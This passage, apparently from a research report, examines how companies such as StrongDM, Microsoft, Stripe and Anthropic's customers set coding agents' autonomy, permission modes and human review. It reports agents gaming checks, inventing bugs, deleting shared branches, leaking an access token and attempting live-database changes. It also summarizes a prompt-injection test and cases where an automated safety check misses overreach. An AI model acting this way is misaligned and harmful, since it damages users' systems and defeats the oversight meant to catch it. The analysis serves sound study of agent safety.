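The imitation services can also introduce errors. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that if an agent misunderstands Slack when it builds the copy, software that fails on the real Slack will pass the tests. StrongDM's comparison with the live service partly addresses this, but it only catches differences that somebody looks for, and the real services keep changing. Chauhan's list of ways a factory fails now includes copies that drift from the real service, checks that test the wrong thing, and agents that learn to satisfy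 the checks instead of the user.

Security is even harder to test, because scenarios mostly describe customers rather than attackers. The same commenter doubted that a tester following these scenarios would try a common attack, typing database commands into a form, without knowing how the code handles them. StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among its testing material but doesn't say how much of it the team does. Another commenter, a former StrongDM customer, vowed never to recommend the company again. This shows a commercial risk in telling customers that nobody has read the code, though it isn't evidence of a flaw.

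By May 2026 Chauhan's advice to other teams was less absolute than the February rules. He likes letting routine changes go through unattended while risky ones wait for a person. He also insists that agents must have the option of changing nothing, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and fix that.

### HumanLayer's return to reading code

HumanLayer, which makes tools for programming with agents, also stopped reading its code in July 2025. It is much closer to a typical startup than StrongDM is. Its investor Y Combinator, which funds startups, lists it as founded in 2023 with a team of one, though that listing may be out of date.

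In *Why Software Factories Fail*, HumanLayer's founder, Dex Horthy (2026), describes eventually hitting a problem that the agent couldn't solve, however carefully he prompted it. He had to work through code he had stopped reading months earlier, while the site was down and users were angry. People at HumanLayer now review the product requirements, architecture and program design before an agent writes the code, and then read the code. Small changes still go straight to the agent.

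Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. In a typical exercise, the model tries to fix a bug and gets a reward if hidden tests pass. Two fixes that pass get the same reward even if one makes the next ten changes harder. The problems caused by the worse fix may not appear for months, too late to affect the reward. StrongDM's satisfaction score has the same limitation, since a scenario checks only what the program does today.

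StrongDM judges code by its results without reading it, as people do with the numbers inside a trained model. On that view, untidy code is harmless as long as agents can keep changing it. But one Hacker News commenter found that agents use far more tokens to add a feature to a messy codebase, and Horthy thinks they begin to struggle after three to six months of rapid changes. StrongDM's team was almost seven months in when McCarthy published his account, which shows no sign of trouble. That counts slightly against Horthy's estimate, though a company announcing its own system is unlikely to describe its failures.

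Horthy acknowledges that he can't prove his broader claim, because no good benchmark measures how well models maintain a codebase over time. He also sells a product for planning agents' work. His trial began before the November 2025 models, which Willison found significantly more reliable. Horthy replies that newer models have improved greatly at isolated tasks but not much at keeping a codebase in order.

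### Evidence from other startups

The best-known figure about startups comes from Y Combinator, which funds them in groups called batches. In March 2025 its chief executive, Garry Tan, said that language models had written 95% of the code in a quarter of the current batch. *Silicon Valley CEO says ‘vibe coding’ lets 10 engineers do the work* (Fore, 2025) reports the figure without explaining how it was measured. The figure covers who wrote the code, not whether the founders read it. Tan also had an interest in promoting it, since he was arguing that ten engineers could now do the work of 50 or 100.

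Interviews could show what founders check, but researchers have interviewed very few people at startups. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) interviewed 22 people in May and June that year, including four at startups with fewer than 50 people and nine at companies with more than 10,000. The study was about designing and building user interfaces, and the founders' work included prototypes of mobile apps. A founder risks much less by not reading the code of a prototype she may soon discard than by releasing unread code to customers. Salerno and colleagues' interviews, described earlier, add one more person from a startup.

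However, prototypes don't always get thrown away. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) built several minimum viable products, first versions with just enough features to try out on users. They report in *Vibe Coding in Practice* that quick, smooth code generation left behind inconsistent designs, security weaknesses and extra maintenance. A startup whose first version succeeds has to live with those problems or pay to fix them. The researchers built their products in-house, so their report covers the kind of software startups make, not how startups behave.

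StrongDM's practice seems to be rare among companies of any size. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* says only a few companies have publicly described going as far. Even PostHog, an enthusiastic user of agents that makes software for analyzing how people use products, has people at least skim 80% or more of the pull requests agents write. Agents write about 70% of its pull requests, so at most about 14% of the total are agent-written changes that nobody has looked at (0.7 × 0.2), though skimming is a weak form of review.

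## Microsoft's rollout of command-line coding agents

Microsoft's researchers have published far more data on how its engineers use coding agents than StrongDM or HumanLayer has. They followed tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. Engineers tended to start using an agent when the people around them did, and early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The study covers adoption and output, but not permission modes or how closely anyone read the agents' code, so it can't show how much autonomy the engineers gave their agents.

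### Who could use which agent

The study covers two agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Both run in the command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking. Unlike some other versions of Copilot, Copilot CLI always works as an agent.

Access to Claude Code depended on licenses. LeadDev, citing The Verge, reports that CoreAI, Microsoft's AI developer tools division, tested Claude Code for several months. Microsoft then asked engineers in Experiences and Devices, which makes Windows, Outlook and Teams, to install it too, and encouraged designers and project managers to experiment with it.

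Engineers can't choose Claude Code without a license, so the researchers analyzed adoption only for Copilot CLI. They excluded two divisions where Claude Code licenses were widespread, as well as people whose licenses Microsoft had taken back. Their analysis of output covers both agents.

The study's main strength is that the researchers knew who had access to Copilot CLI but didn't use it. Public repositories don't show whether a developer who left no traces of an agent had access to one, and they contain only the work Microsoft releases as open source. With Microsoft's internal records, the researchers could combine data on tool use with personnel records and pull requests, and follow the same person from week to week. They still missed some work because they counted pull requests only in Azure DevOps, one of the systems Microsoft's engineers use to store and review code.

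### Who tried Copilot CLI and who kept using it

The study uses two statistical models. The first estimates the odds that an engineer who hasn't yet tried Copilot CLI will do so in a given week, accounting for what the engineer's colleagues and managers have done and the engineer's own past coding, career stage and time at the company. The second estimates which of the engineers who tried it went on to use it on at least five of the first 14 days.

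Colleagues made the biggest difference to whether an engineer first tried the tool. The odds were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager used it, and 82% higher where the engineer's direct manager did. The change in probability is smaller. If an engineer would otherwise have a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week, the first increase brings that chance to about 14%, and the second brings it to about 9%.

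Seniority was a much weaker guide to adoption than who an engineer worked with. Compared with mid-level engineers, the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of adoption, and the next grade up had about 22% higher odds. Managers were no different from mid-level engineers. Time at the company hardly mattered, except that people in their first year had 11% higher odds than those who had been there five to 15 years.

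Influence may not explain all of this, because engineers under the same senior manager often work on related products, and an agent that suits one of them probably suits the others. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate influence from such similarities. They also can't tell whether a manager who used the tool was setting an example or giving an order.

An engineer's code reviewers probably had the closest view of an agent's work, yet even heavy use among them was associated with only 54% higher odds of adoption. Shared circumstances or pressure from management may therefore have mattered more than seeing good results, though the comparison is rough because the groups differ in size.

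Microsoft's engineers were certainly under some pressure to use AI tools. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard of the heaviest token users since January, with very senior engineers in the top five. A company-wide leaderboard can't by itself explain why some groups took up Copilot CLI and others didn't, though it could if some managers cared more about the ranking than others.

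Whether people kept using the tool depended more on how much they coded. Engineers who had been merging at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of continuing, while those merging fewer had 13% or 14% higher odds. Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to stay with it. The researchers suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to.

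### How the researchers arrived at 24%

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers needed to know how many pull requests adopters would have merged without an agent:

1. They took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.
2. They took a sample of engineers who never used either agent, divided it at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average output per day.
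3. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before 5 January, to capture how the adopters' output rose and fell with those ten averages.
4. They used the ten averages from the next 115 days to forecast what the adopters would have merged without agents. The adopters actually merged 24% more than the forecast, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

This method removes the effects of anything that affects everyone at once, such as a public holiday, but not of something that affects only the adopters, such as a product launch in teams that took up agents early. As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the adopters were probably not already pulling ahead that autumn, though something else could still have changed for them in January.

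The gain also lasted, at 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. Both figures are uncertain enough that the drop may be chance. Researchers studying open-source projects that used Cursor had found an early gain that disappeared by the third month.

The second method compares each engineer's weeks using an agent to their own weeks without one, so differences in skill between engineers can't distort the result.

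| Comparison | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|
| Early adopters, against the forecast | +24.0% |
| Same engineer, three days of use in a week against none | +15.0% |
| Same engineer, five or more days of use against none | +50.1% |
| Copilot CLI users, weeks with any use against none | +24.9% |
| Claude Code users, weeks with any use against none | +11.4% |

The 50% figure probably overstates the effect of using an agent. An engineer who spends a week on vacation or in planning meetings won't use an agent or merge much code. The researchers note that engineers may also have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used agents heavily.

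The gap between the two agents is just as hard to interpret, because the figures come from different people, who may have used the tools for different kinds of work. The researchers think Copilot CLI may also fit better with how Microsoft's engineers work. They are Microsoft employees and disclose that the company's sale of Copilot may have shaped their interpretation.

### Who gained most, and what a merged pull request is worth

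Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more in weeks with three days of use. Engineers at more junior levels and managers at more senior levels gained more. The estimate was especially high for people in their first year at Microsoft. The researchers left out anyone who had been there less than six months when they first used an agent, but some of those who remained may still have been settling in and would have sped up anyway.

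So junior engineers were less likely to try the tool but got more out of it, at least by this measure. One of the 609 staff who answered the researchers' survey, however, doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively as senior developers. The output figures don't refute this. Junior engineers' extra pull requests may be harder to review, and the figures don't include the time senior engineers spend reviewing them.

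Merged pull requests are an imperfect measure in other ways too. Correcting a spelling mistake can count as much as replacing a login system, and an engineer who splits one change into three triples the count. A change can also pass review and still make the code harder to maintain. Horthy had this problem at HumanLayer, where it took months to surface, so a 16-week study could easily miss it. The researchers regard quality as the main open question.

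### What engineers said about oversight

The survey comments come closest to describing autonomy. One principal-level developer said that a coding assignment often took five to ten prompts to clarify what was wanted and several more to report errors. The agent worked for 10 to 15 minutes after each prompt, while the developer reviewed other people's code or went to meetings. Ten prompts would mean about two hours of work that the developer didn't watch, with checks between prompts. A measure of actions per instruction would show considerable autonomy, although the developer kept steering the work.

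Another respondent thought the tools suited senior developers because they can divide the work into small pieces and review each for "correctness, completeness, and sanity". Dhanorkar and colleagues heard much the same in their interviews, mostly with Microsoft developers. A third respondent reported making changes with "nearly 100% of the code written by Copilot CLI agent", including splitting a huge test project into five files. They said they would never have taken on changes this large before, but didn't say in the comment whether they read all the resulting code.

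These comments describe what some engineers do, but they don't show how common those practices are. Several respondents mention a workshop on the tools, so the survey may have reached people who were already interested in agents.

### Licenses, data rules and budgets

Microsoft can overrule individual engineers' choice of coding agent. Angelo (2026) reported in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* that by 22 May 2026 the company had begun canceling most of its direct Claude Code licenses. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* adds that Microsoft planned to end use of Claude Code in Experiences and Devices by late June. Both accounts rely on The Verge, so they don't confirm each other.

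Microsoft officially said it wanted to settle on one tool that it could adapt to its own code and security requirements. The Verge's sources said it also wanted to save money before the financial year ended on 30 June. According to The Decoder, Claude Code had become so popular inside the company that it was undermining Microsoft's own product. The decision didn't necessarily reduce the autonomy engineers gave coding agents, because they could still use Anthropic's models through Copilot CLI, which is also an agent.

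The company also restricts individual models. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data from that model for at least 30 days, and for up to two years if its systems flag the content. The restriction reflects Microsoft's tolerance for the risk of storing confidential material on another company's servers. That risk is the same whether an engineer approves every command or uses bypass mode.

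The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (2026) reports that Microsoft then capped every division's token spending, starting in July 2026, and switched its default internal model to a cheaper one from OpenAI. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, which the leaderboard had encouraged. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes Microsoft as one of the last major companies to limit token spending.

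By October the limits were tighter. Sina Finance's *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (2026), a Chinese news item based on unnamed sources, reports that Microsoft had expected to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology for its staff but cut that budget by more than a third. In the Cloud and AI division, which has over 60,000 employees, the monthly limit per person fell from $100,000 to about $10,000 for most uses. Executives can now see each employee's daily use and which models they call through Copilot. Meta is also trying to reduce its employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*.

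The new $10,000 limit wouldn't affect most employees. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* describes a spreadsheet in which about 350 employees voluntarily reported their AI spending. The median in Cloud and AI was $325 a month, about a thirtieth of the limit, though a few people there reported up to $15,000. The sample is small and self-selected, so the true median could be quite different.

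The spending limit is most likely to affect people who give agents a lot of autonomy. An engineer who approves each step spends slowly because the agent keeps stopping to wait, while someone who leaves ten agents running overnight can spend far more. A budget can therefore discourage unsupervised work even if nobody at the company worries about what the agents might break. Administrators can also restrict permission modes, but the study has no data on whether Microsoft's administrators did so.

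### Unattended agents at Stripe

Stripe, a large payments company, built its own coding agents, called minions, which work unsupervised. A typical run starts with an engineer's Slack message and ends with a pull request. Stripe's first article about them, *Minions*, reported that the company merged over 1,000 of these pull requests a week. They contain no human-written code, but a person reviews each one. Stripe's second article raises the figure to over 1,300, which InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (March 2026) also reported.

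Stripe lets agents go from an instruction to a finished change without a person stepping in, even though mistakes in its software can cost its customers money. This is hard to reconcile with the view that enterprises keep their agents under close control. Stripe says that its developers' attention is one of its scarcest resources, and that unattended agents let them hand off several tasks at once. Its developers can still plan and work alongside Claude and Cursor when they prefer.

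Stripe gives its agents this freedom but still has people review the code, whereas StrongDM's team neither writes nor reads it. Stripe's agents also work in isolated cloud environments, which limit the damage from a bad command. So Stripe may be no more willing to accept harm than a company that makes its engineers approve every command. It has moved its main safeguards from individual actions to the environment and the final review. Building such environments takes money and engineers, which a large company can spare more easily than a startup with five developers.

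The Stripe figures come from the company's own engineering site. They are counts, so they don't show what share of Stripe's code the minions write or how carefully people review 1,300 pull requests a week.

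## Permission settings, and who sets them in a company

Like Stripe, many individual users of Claude Code have given up step-by-step approval. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic's published figures on bypass mode aren't split by type of organization, so we can't tell from them whether startups use it more than enterprises. The evidence about companies mostly concerns the settings that Anthropic and administrators chose for them.

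### How users handle permission prompts

In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, and partly to users changing a default that made them approve every action. But the study covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, which would account for some of the rise.

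Difficult tasks also get less step-by-step oversight. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers on its API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people sometimes give an agent more freedom because supervising it would take too long.

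The mid-2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had at some point either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% includes both people who stopped the agent from asking before each test run and people who switched off nearly every check.

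Users can also write allow rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. In June, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in the terminal had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. If both percentages refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, leaving little to check in Manual mode. If they refer only to people who wrote rules, about one user in four has a broad rule. Either way, many sessions that a researcher would classify as Manual are close to bypass mode in practice.

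Users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think harder about plans, which is plausible. But the two kinds of rejection aren't equivalent, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and the button for it is labelled "No, keep planning".

The 25% figure for bypass mode isn't split by organization. It is also a share of sessions, so a few people who start dozens a day could account for much of it. And since Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated containers, some of the sessions may have run where the agent had nothing valuable to damage.

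### The August 2026 change of default

Until August 2026, Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode unless someone had chosen otherwise. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and Team plans a week later. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers, for companies paying through the API, and for those using Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Anthropic said it did this to give administrators time to review the change.

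For a few weeks, then, the same product gave agents more freedom by default in a small company than in a large one. The difference is easy to date from Anthropic's release notes:

| Customers | When auto mode became the default for interactive sessions |
|---|---|
| Individual and Team plans | 14 August 2026 |
| Cloud-provider customers | 25 September 2026 |
| Enterprise plans and API accounts | 28 September 2026 |
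| Organizations set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Still Manual in late November 2026 |

Enterprise customers were therefore only 45 days behind. By late November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the built-in default for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, on every plan and provider. Enterprises that postpone updates may still start in Manual mode, because older versions keep the old rule. HIPAA affects the default for organizations with the HIPAA setup, but they can still switch to auto or bypass mode.

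In October Anthropic followed the same order in most of its other Claude apps. It made auto mode the default for Individual and Team plans first, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default on their plans.

The default changed in the opposite direction for scripts that run the agent with no one present. On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of those runs, including those through cloud providers, and on 16 October it switched them back to Manual. Manual is the most restrictive mode for an unattended script because, with nobody there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance through a rule or a program.

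Enterprises may have got auto mode later for reasons besides corporate caution. The automated check uses extra tokens, which Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for in August, while other customers still paid. It removed most of the remaining charges on 19 September and changed the remaining defaults within nine days. Had it moved everyone in August, many companies would have paid for a check they hadn't requested. Anthropic also had to coordinate with the cloud providers, whose customers had been able to opt in only since early June (Anthropic, 2026).

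If Anthropic published the modes people used on each plan before and after the change, researchers could use the staggered dates to see how many Team and Enterprise users deliberately switched back to Manual. Researchers can't do this with the August figures, which combine all plans and mostly predate the change.

### What administrators can control

Anthropic's managed settings let a company override personal and project settings on every machine it deploys them to, with a few exceptions where a developer's stricter value still counts. Account owners on both Team and Enterprise plans can set them from a web page. A startup with five developers therefore has many of the same controls as a bank, though it is less likely to employ someone to configure them.

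These controls vary in strength:

- **Setting a default mode** determines how sessions start. A developer can still switch modes with a keystroke, or name a different mode when starting the program.
- **Removing a mode** takes the choice away. Administrators can disable auto mode, bypass mode or both.
- **Denying an action** blocks it in every mode. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because a company can also give the automated check softer instructions, and a developer's own exceptions can override those.

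A company that says its default is Manual may still have engineers who work in bypass mode all day, so you would need to know which modes it has removed to know how much autonomy it permits. Administrators have been able to remove auto mode since its launch, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the setting for doing so.

Companies also use managed settings to give agents more freedom. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

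Speed matters to these companies as well. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's account of three such customers, Vorwerck (2026) argues that human approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has research agents work overnight and deliver pull requests for people to review in the morning. At Adobe, a team responsible for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries also runs its agents in auto mode and reviews the finished pull requests. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the feature, so their examples show that companies with sensitive data or large operations sometimes choose auto mode, but not how often.

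At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one action that the automated check blocked. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is "doing real work", but the blocks could be mostly false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶), if the errors are independent. An average Claude Code user reaches 26 actions in about three instructions. False alarms probably cluster in certain projects, and Gusto's rate may differ, but the 10% alone doesn't show that the check prevented any harm.

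Other companies that offer coding agents give administrators similar controls. *Managed settings (organization policy)*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a policy file for its agent, CoCo, that only someone with administrator rights can change. Some of the file's rules work only in the command-line version. For example, the desktop app doesn't enforce restrictions on which accounts developers can use. OpenAI's Codex also has a policy file, according to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a page from PromptArmor, a company that designs such policies. These controls suggest that vendors expect large customers to ask for them, but they don't show how many customers use them to restrict autonomy.

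### A test of human approval

An experiment that Anthropic published with the August announcement challenges the usual view that Manual is the cautious permission mode and every other mode trades safety for speed. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

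Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts also make it possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode would have caught only six more commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is strong evidence for approval fatigue because both figures come from testers working in the same artificial conditions.

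The 13.6% figure is less reliable as an estimate of what engineers do at work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own code and no customers to harm. Approving a command that deletes everything does less damage there than on a company's servers, and some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the vendor was measuring. If they thought it was how fast they finished the coding task, they had a reason to approve commands without checking them.

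The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The result needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate. That rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier test, which suggests that false alarms are fairly rare, but the figure came from a previous version and from Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and users who don't have to stop to approve actions can give the agent more work. Anthropic reports in the announcement that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't say whether they were already more productive before they turned auto mode on, as enthusiasts often are.

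Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other weaknesses. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a company with confidential code may well refuse. People may also choose different modes for different tasks. Because every session had already been flagged, the percentages don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

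Auto mode did worse in a smaller test on real mistakes. Before the August announcement, Anthropic had collected 52 cases from its employees' sessions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

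Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. To do better than the check in that test, a user would have to catch more than about 83% of such mistakes. Some experienced engineers surely can, at least for the first few prompts of the day. But if a company's engineers approve almost everything by the afternoon, Manual mode protects it much less than its administrators may think.

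Approval can also catch mistakes that aren't dangerous. Manual mode shows the user each edit before it happens, so an engineer who reads the edits may notice that the agent is building the wrong feature. Auto mode isn't designed to catch that, and it doesn't normally check edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review and undo them later. A company that switches from Manual to auto mode therefore depends more on reviewing the finished code.

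Outside attackers are a separate danger, because they can hide instructions in a web page in the hope that the agent will obey them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. An automated reviewer in Codex made a much bigger difference for one of OpenAI's models, cutting the attack success rate from 19% to just under 6%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly afterwards, so these results are poor evidence about which company's agent is safer today.

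### Risk tolerance as an explanation

According to the risk-tolerance explanation, organizations restrict agents when a mistake could cost more than they are willing to accept in exchange for speed. Suppose skipping permission prompts saves $30 of an engineer's time a day, but on one day in 10,000 the agent does something harmful that the engineer would have stopped. On average, skipping the prompts pays off if the harm costs less than $300,000 ($30 × 10,000). A startup without customers could hardly lose that much from a deleted database, but a payroll company could lose far more.

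In this example, the two companies could have the same attitude to risk and still choose differently, because one has more to lose. Attitude can also matter. A startup with six months of money left may accept a gamble that an established company would refuse, since the startup will probably fail anyway if it moves slowly.

An engineer who uses bypass mode saves time, but the employer and its customers bear most of the damage if something goes wrong. The first time someone opens an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Even if an employee accepts, any data lost is still the company's. This gives companies a reason to use managed settings even when they trust their engineers. A hobbyist gets both the benefit and most of the loss, so this conflict doesn't arise. The risk can still be serious,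 because an agent in bypass mode on a home computer may be able to delete family photos as well as code.

Losses also differ in whether anyone can undo them. On the scale Anthropic used to grade harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Irreversible actions seem rare. In the February study, a model judged that 0.8% of actions through the API couldn't be undone. A company can therefore restrict those few and let the agent do everything else freely. Auto mode's standard rules take roughly this approach. They block mass deletion of cloud storage, releases to a live product and the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, but let the agent edit the project and install software the project lists.

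Regulation, audits and customer contracts can limit a company's choices regardless of what its managers would tolerate. The clearest example in Claude Code is the Manual default for organizations with the HIPAA setup. An auditor may want to know who approved a change. A log showing that someone approved 97% of prompts identifies that person, but it is weak evidence that they thought about each change. In October Anthropic added the permission mode and the automated check's verdict to the activity logs that companies can collect. An auditor can now tell the check's decisions from those made by fixed rules. Auto mode's standard rules stop the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. A company that has promised its customers human review of every change could therefore use auto mode, but it couldn't work like StrongDM's team.

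Risk tolerance does explain why companies want these controls. It is less successful at predicting how much freedom they give agents.

In an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash*, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. This fits a widespread concern about risk, but Claude Code still started in Manual mode at the time, so some respondents may have kept the default. Those who block unapproved changes could still approve nearly every request.

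The survey found large differences between industries in daily use of agents at work:

| Industry | Use agents daily |
|---|---|
| Fintech | 55% |
| Software development | 44% |
| Healthcare | 36% |
| Government | 35% |
| Banking and financial services | 31% |
| Retail and consumer services | 31% |
| Energy | 17% |

The sensitivity of the work doesn't seem to determine how companies use agents. Fintech companies and banks are 24 points apart, although both handle other people's money, and retail isn't well ahead of banking, although its work is presumably less sensitive. Fintech companies tend to be younger and to have newer software, which may matter more than the consequences of a payment going wrong. They may also face lighter regulation than banks, depending on the service and the country.

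The industry figures are weak evidence, however. The survey lists 13 industries, so the groups averaged at most about 85 people. If the fintech and banking groups had 50 people each, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 19 points. The figures also measure adoption rather than how much autonomy people give their agents.

After its agents caused trouble, Anthropic built the automated check and made auto mode the default for its own staff, whereas the risk-tolerance explanation suggests that a company would tighten human review. Anthropic's internal record of such cases includes agents deleting branches of shared code after misunderstanding an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic reports that the check later stopped an agent from shutting down processes on about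 2,000 parts of its computing system, which would have interrupted AI training on hundreds of chips.

Anthropic has a lot to lose from such a mistake, but it chose to reduce the danger without returning to step-by-step approval. It also has unusual expertise and a product to promote, so other companies may react differently. Still, its response shows that the permission mode is a poor measure of risk tolerance, because a company can be very worried about harm and also decide that asking its engineers to approve every step is a bad way to prevent it.

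Employees don't always follow the company's decision. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects evidence on AI tools that staff use without approval. In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Most of this probably involved chatbots. For coding tools, the paper cites a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Some of them had also installed extra tools for agents that were missing from their company's central inventory. Running two coding environments isn't evidence of breaking the rules, since a company may approve both.

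These figures show why an official policy can be misleading, though they don't measure how much autonomy people gave unapproved agents. Managed settings apply only to the software and machines that a company controls. If the company removes bypass mode from Claude Code, an engineer may still be able to install a different agent or use a personal laptop. One senior engineer in Orosz's interviews was sure that colleagues were already using unapproved tools.

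Such agents are hard to find because contacting a remote service and running commands is also what ordinary development software does. Canale and Soulis built a detector that identifies the service as well as the behavior. It found every one of their 12 test agents in most runs, but an agent that worked only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. They also cite a mathematical model of workplace AI rules in which a ban leaves nearly as much risk as doing nothing, though that result depends on assumptions about how many people ignore the ban. Gusto seems to have made a similar judgment about its own engineers.

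## Agent use on GitHub by a project's age, size and team

Risk tolerance is a poor predictor of how much freedom companies give coding agents, and the state of their code might be a better one. Agents work better on small new apps than on old systems. Large companies usually have more old code than startups, so their caution about that code could easily be mistaken for low risk tolerance.

Public GitHub projects show their age and size, and often whether an agent worked on them, but rarely how closely anyone supervised the agent. Nearly all the evidence from them is therefore about adoption rather than autonomy. Agents are much more common in new projects than in old ones, even within the same company. Large projects are more likely than small ones to have adopted an agent, but agents do a smaller share of the visible work in them.

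### How a repository reveals an agent

Robbes and colleagues searched their 128,018 projects for traces of 63 agents. They chose projects with at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits (a commit is one saved set of changes), which leaves out most weekend experiments. They looked for three kinds of trace:

- **Files.** Many agents read a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Some developers keep these files off GitHub, but the project's list of files to leave out may still name them.
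- **Commit labels.** An agent may add itself to a commit as author or co-author.
- **Pull requests.** Some agents put their work on branches with recognizable names. Those from Codex usually start with "codex/".

The estimate that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted an agent by February 2026 takes three steps:

1. An agent's files, or a mention of them in the list of files to leave out, turned up in 15,467 projects. That is 12.1% of the total.
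2. Of the other 112,551 projects, 12,951 had commits that the researchers could attribute to an agent. Adding them gives 28,418 projects, or 22.2%.
3. Only 61% of the projects with files also had such commits. If commits reveal the same share of agent users among projects without files, then the 12,951 are 61% of a true total of about 21,220. That raises the estimate to 28.7%.

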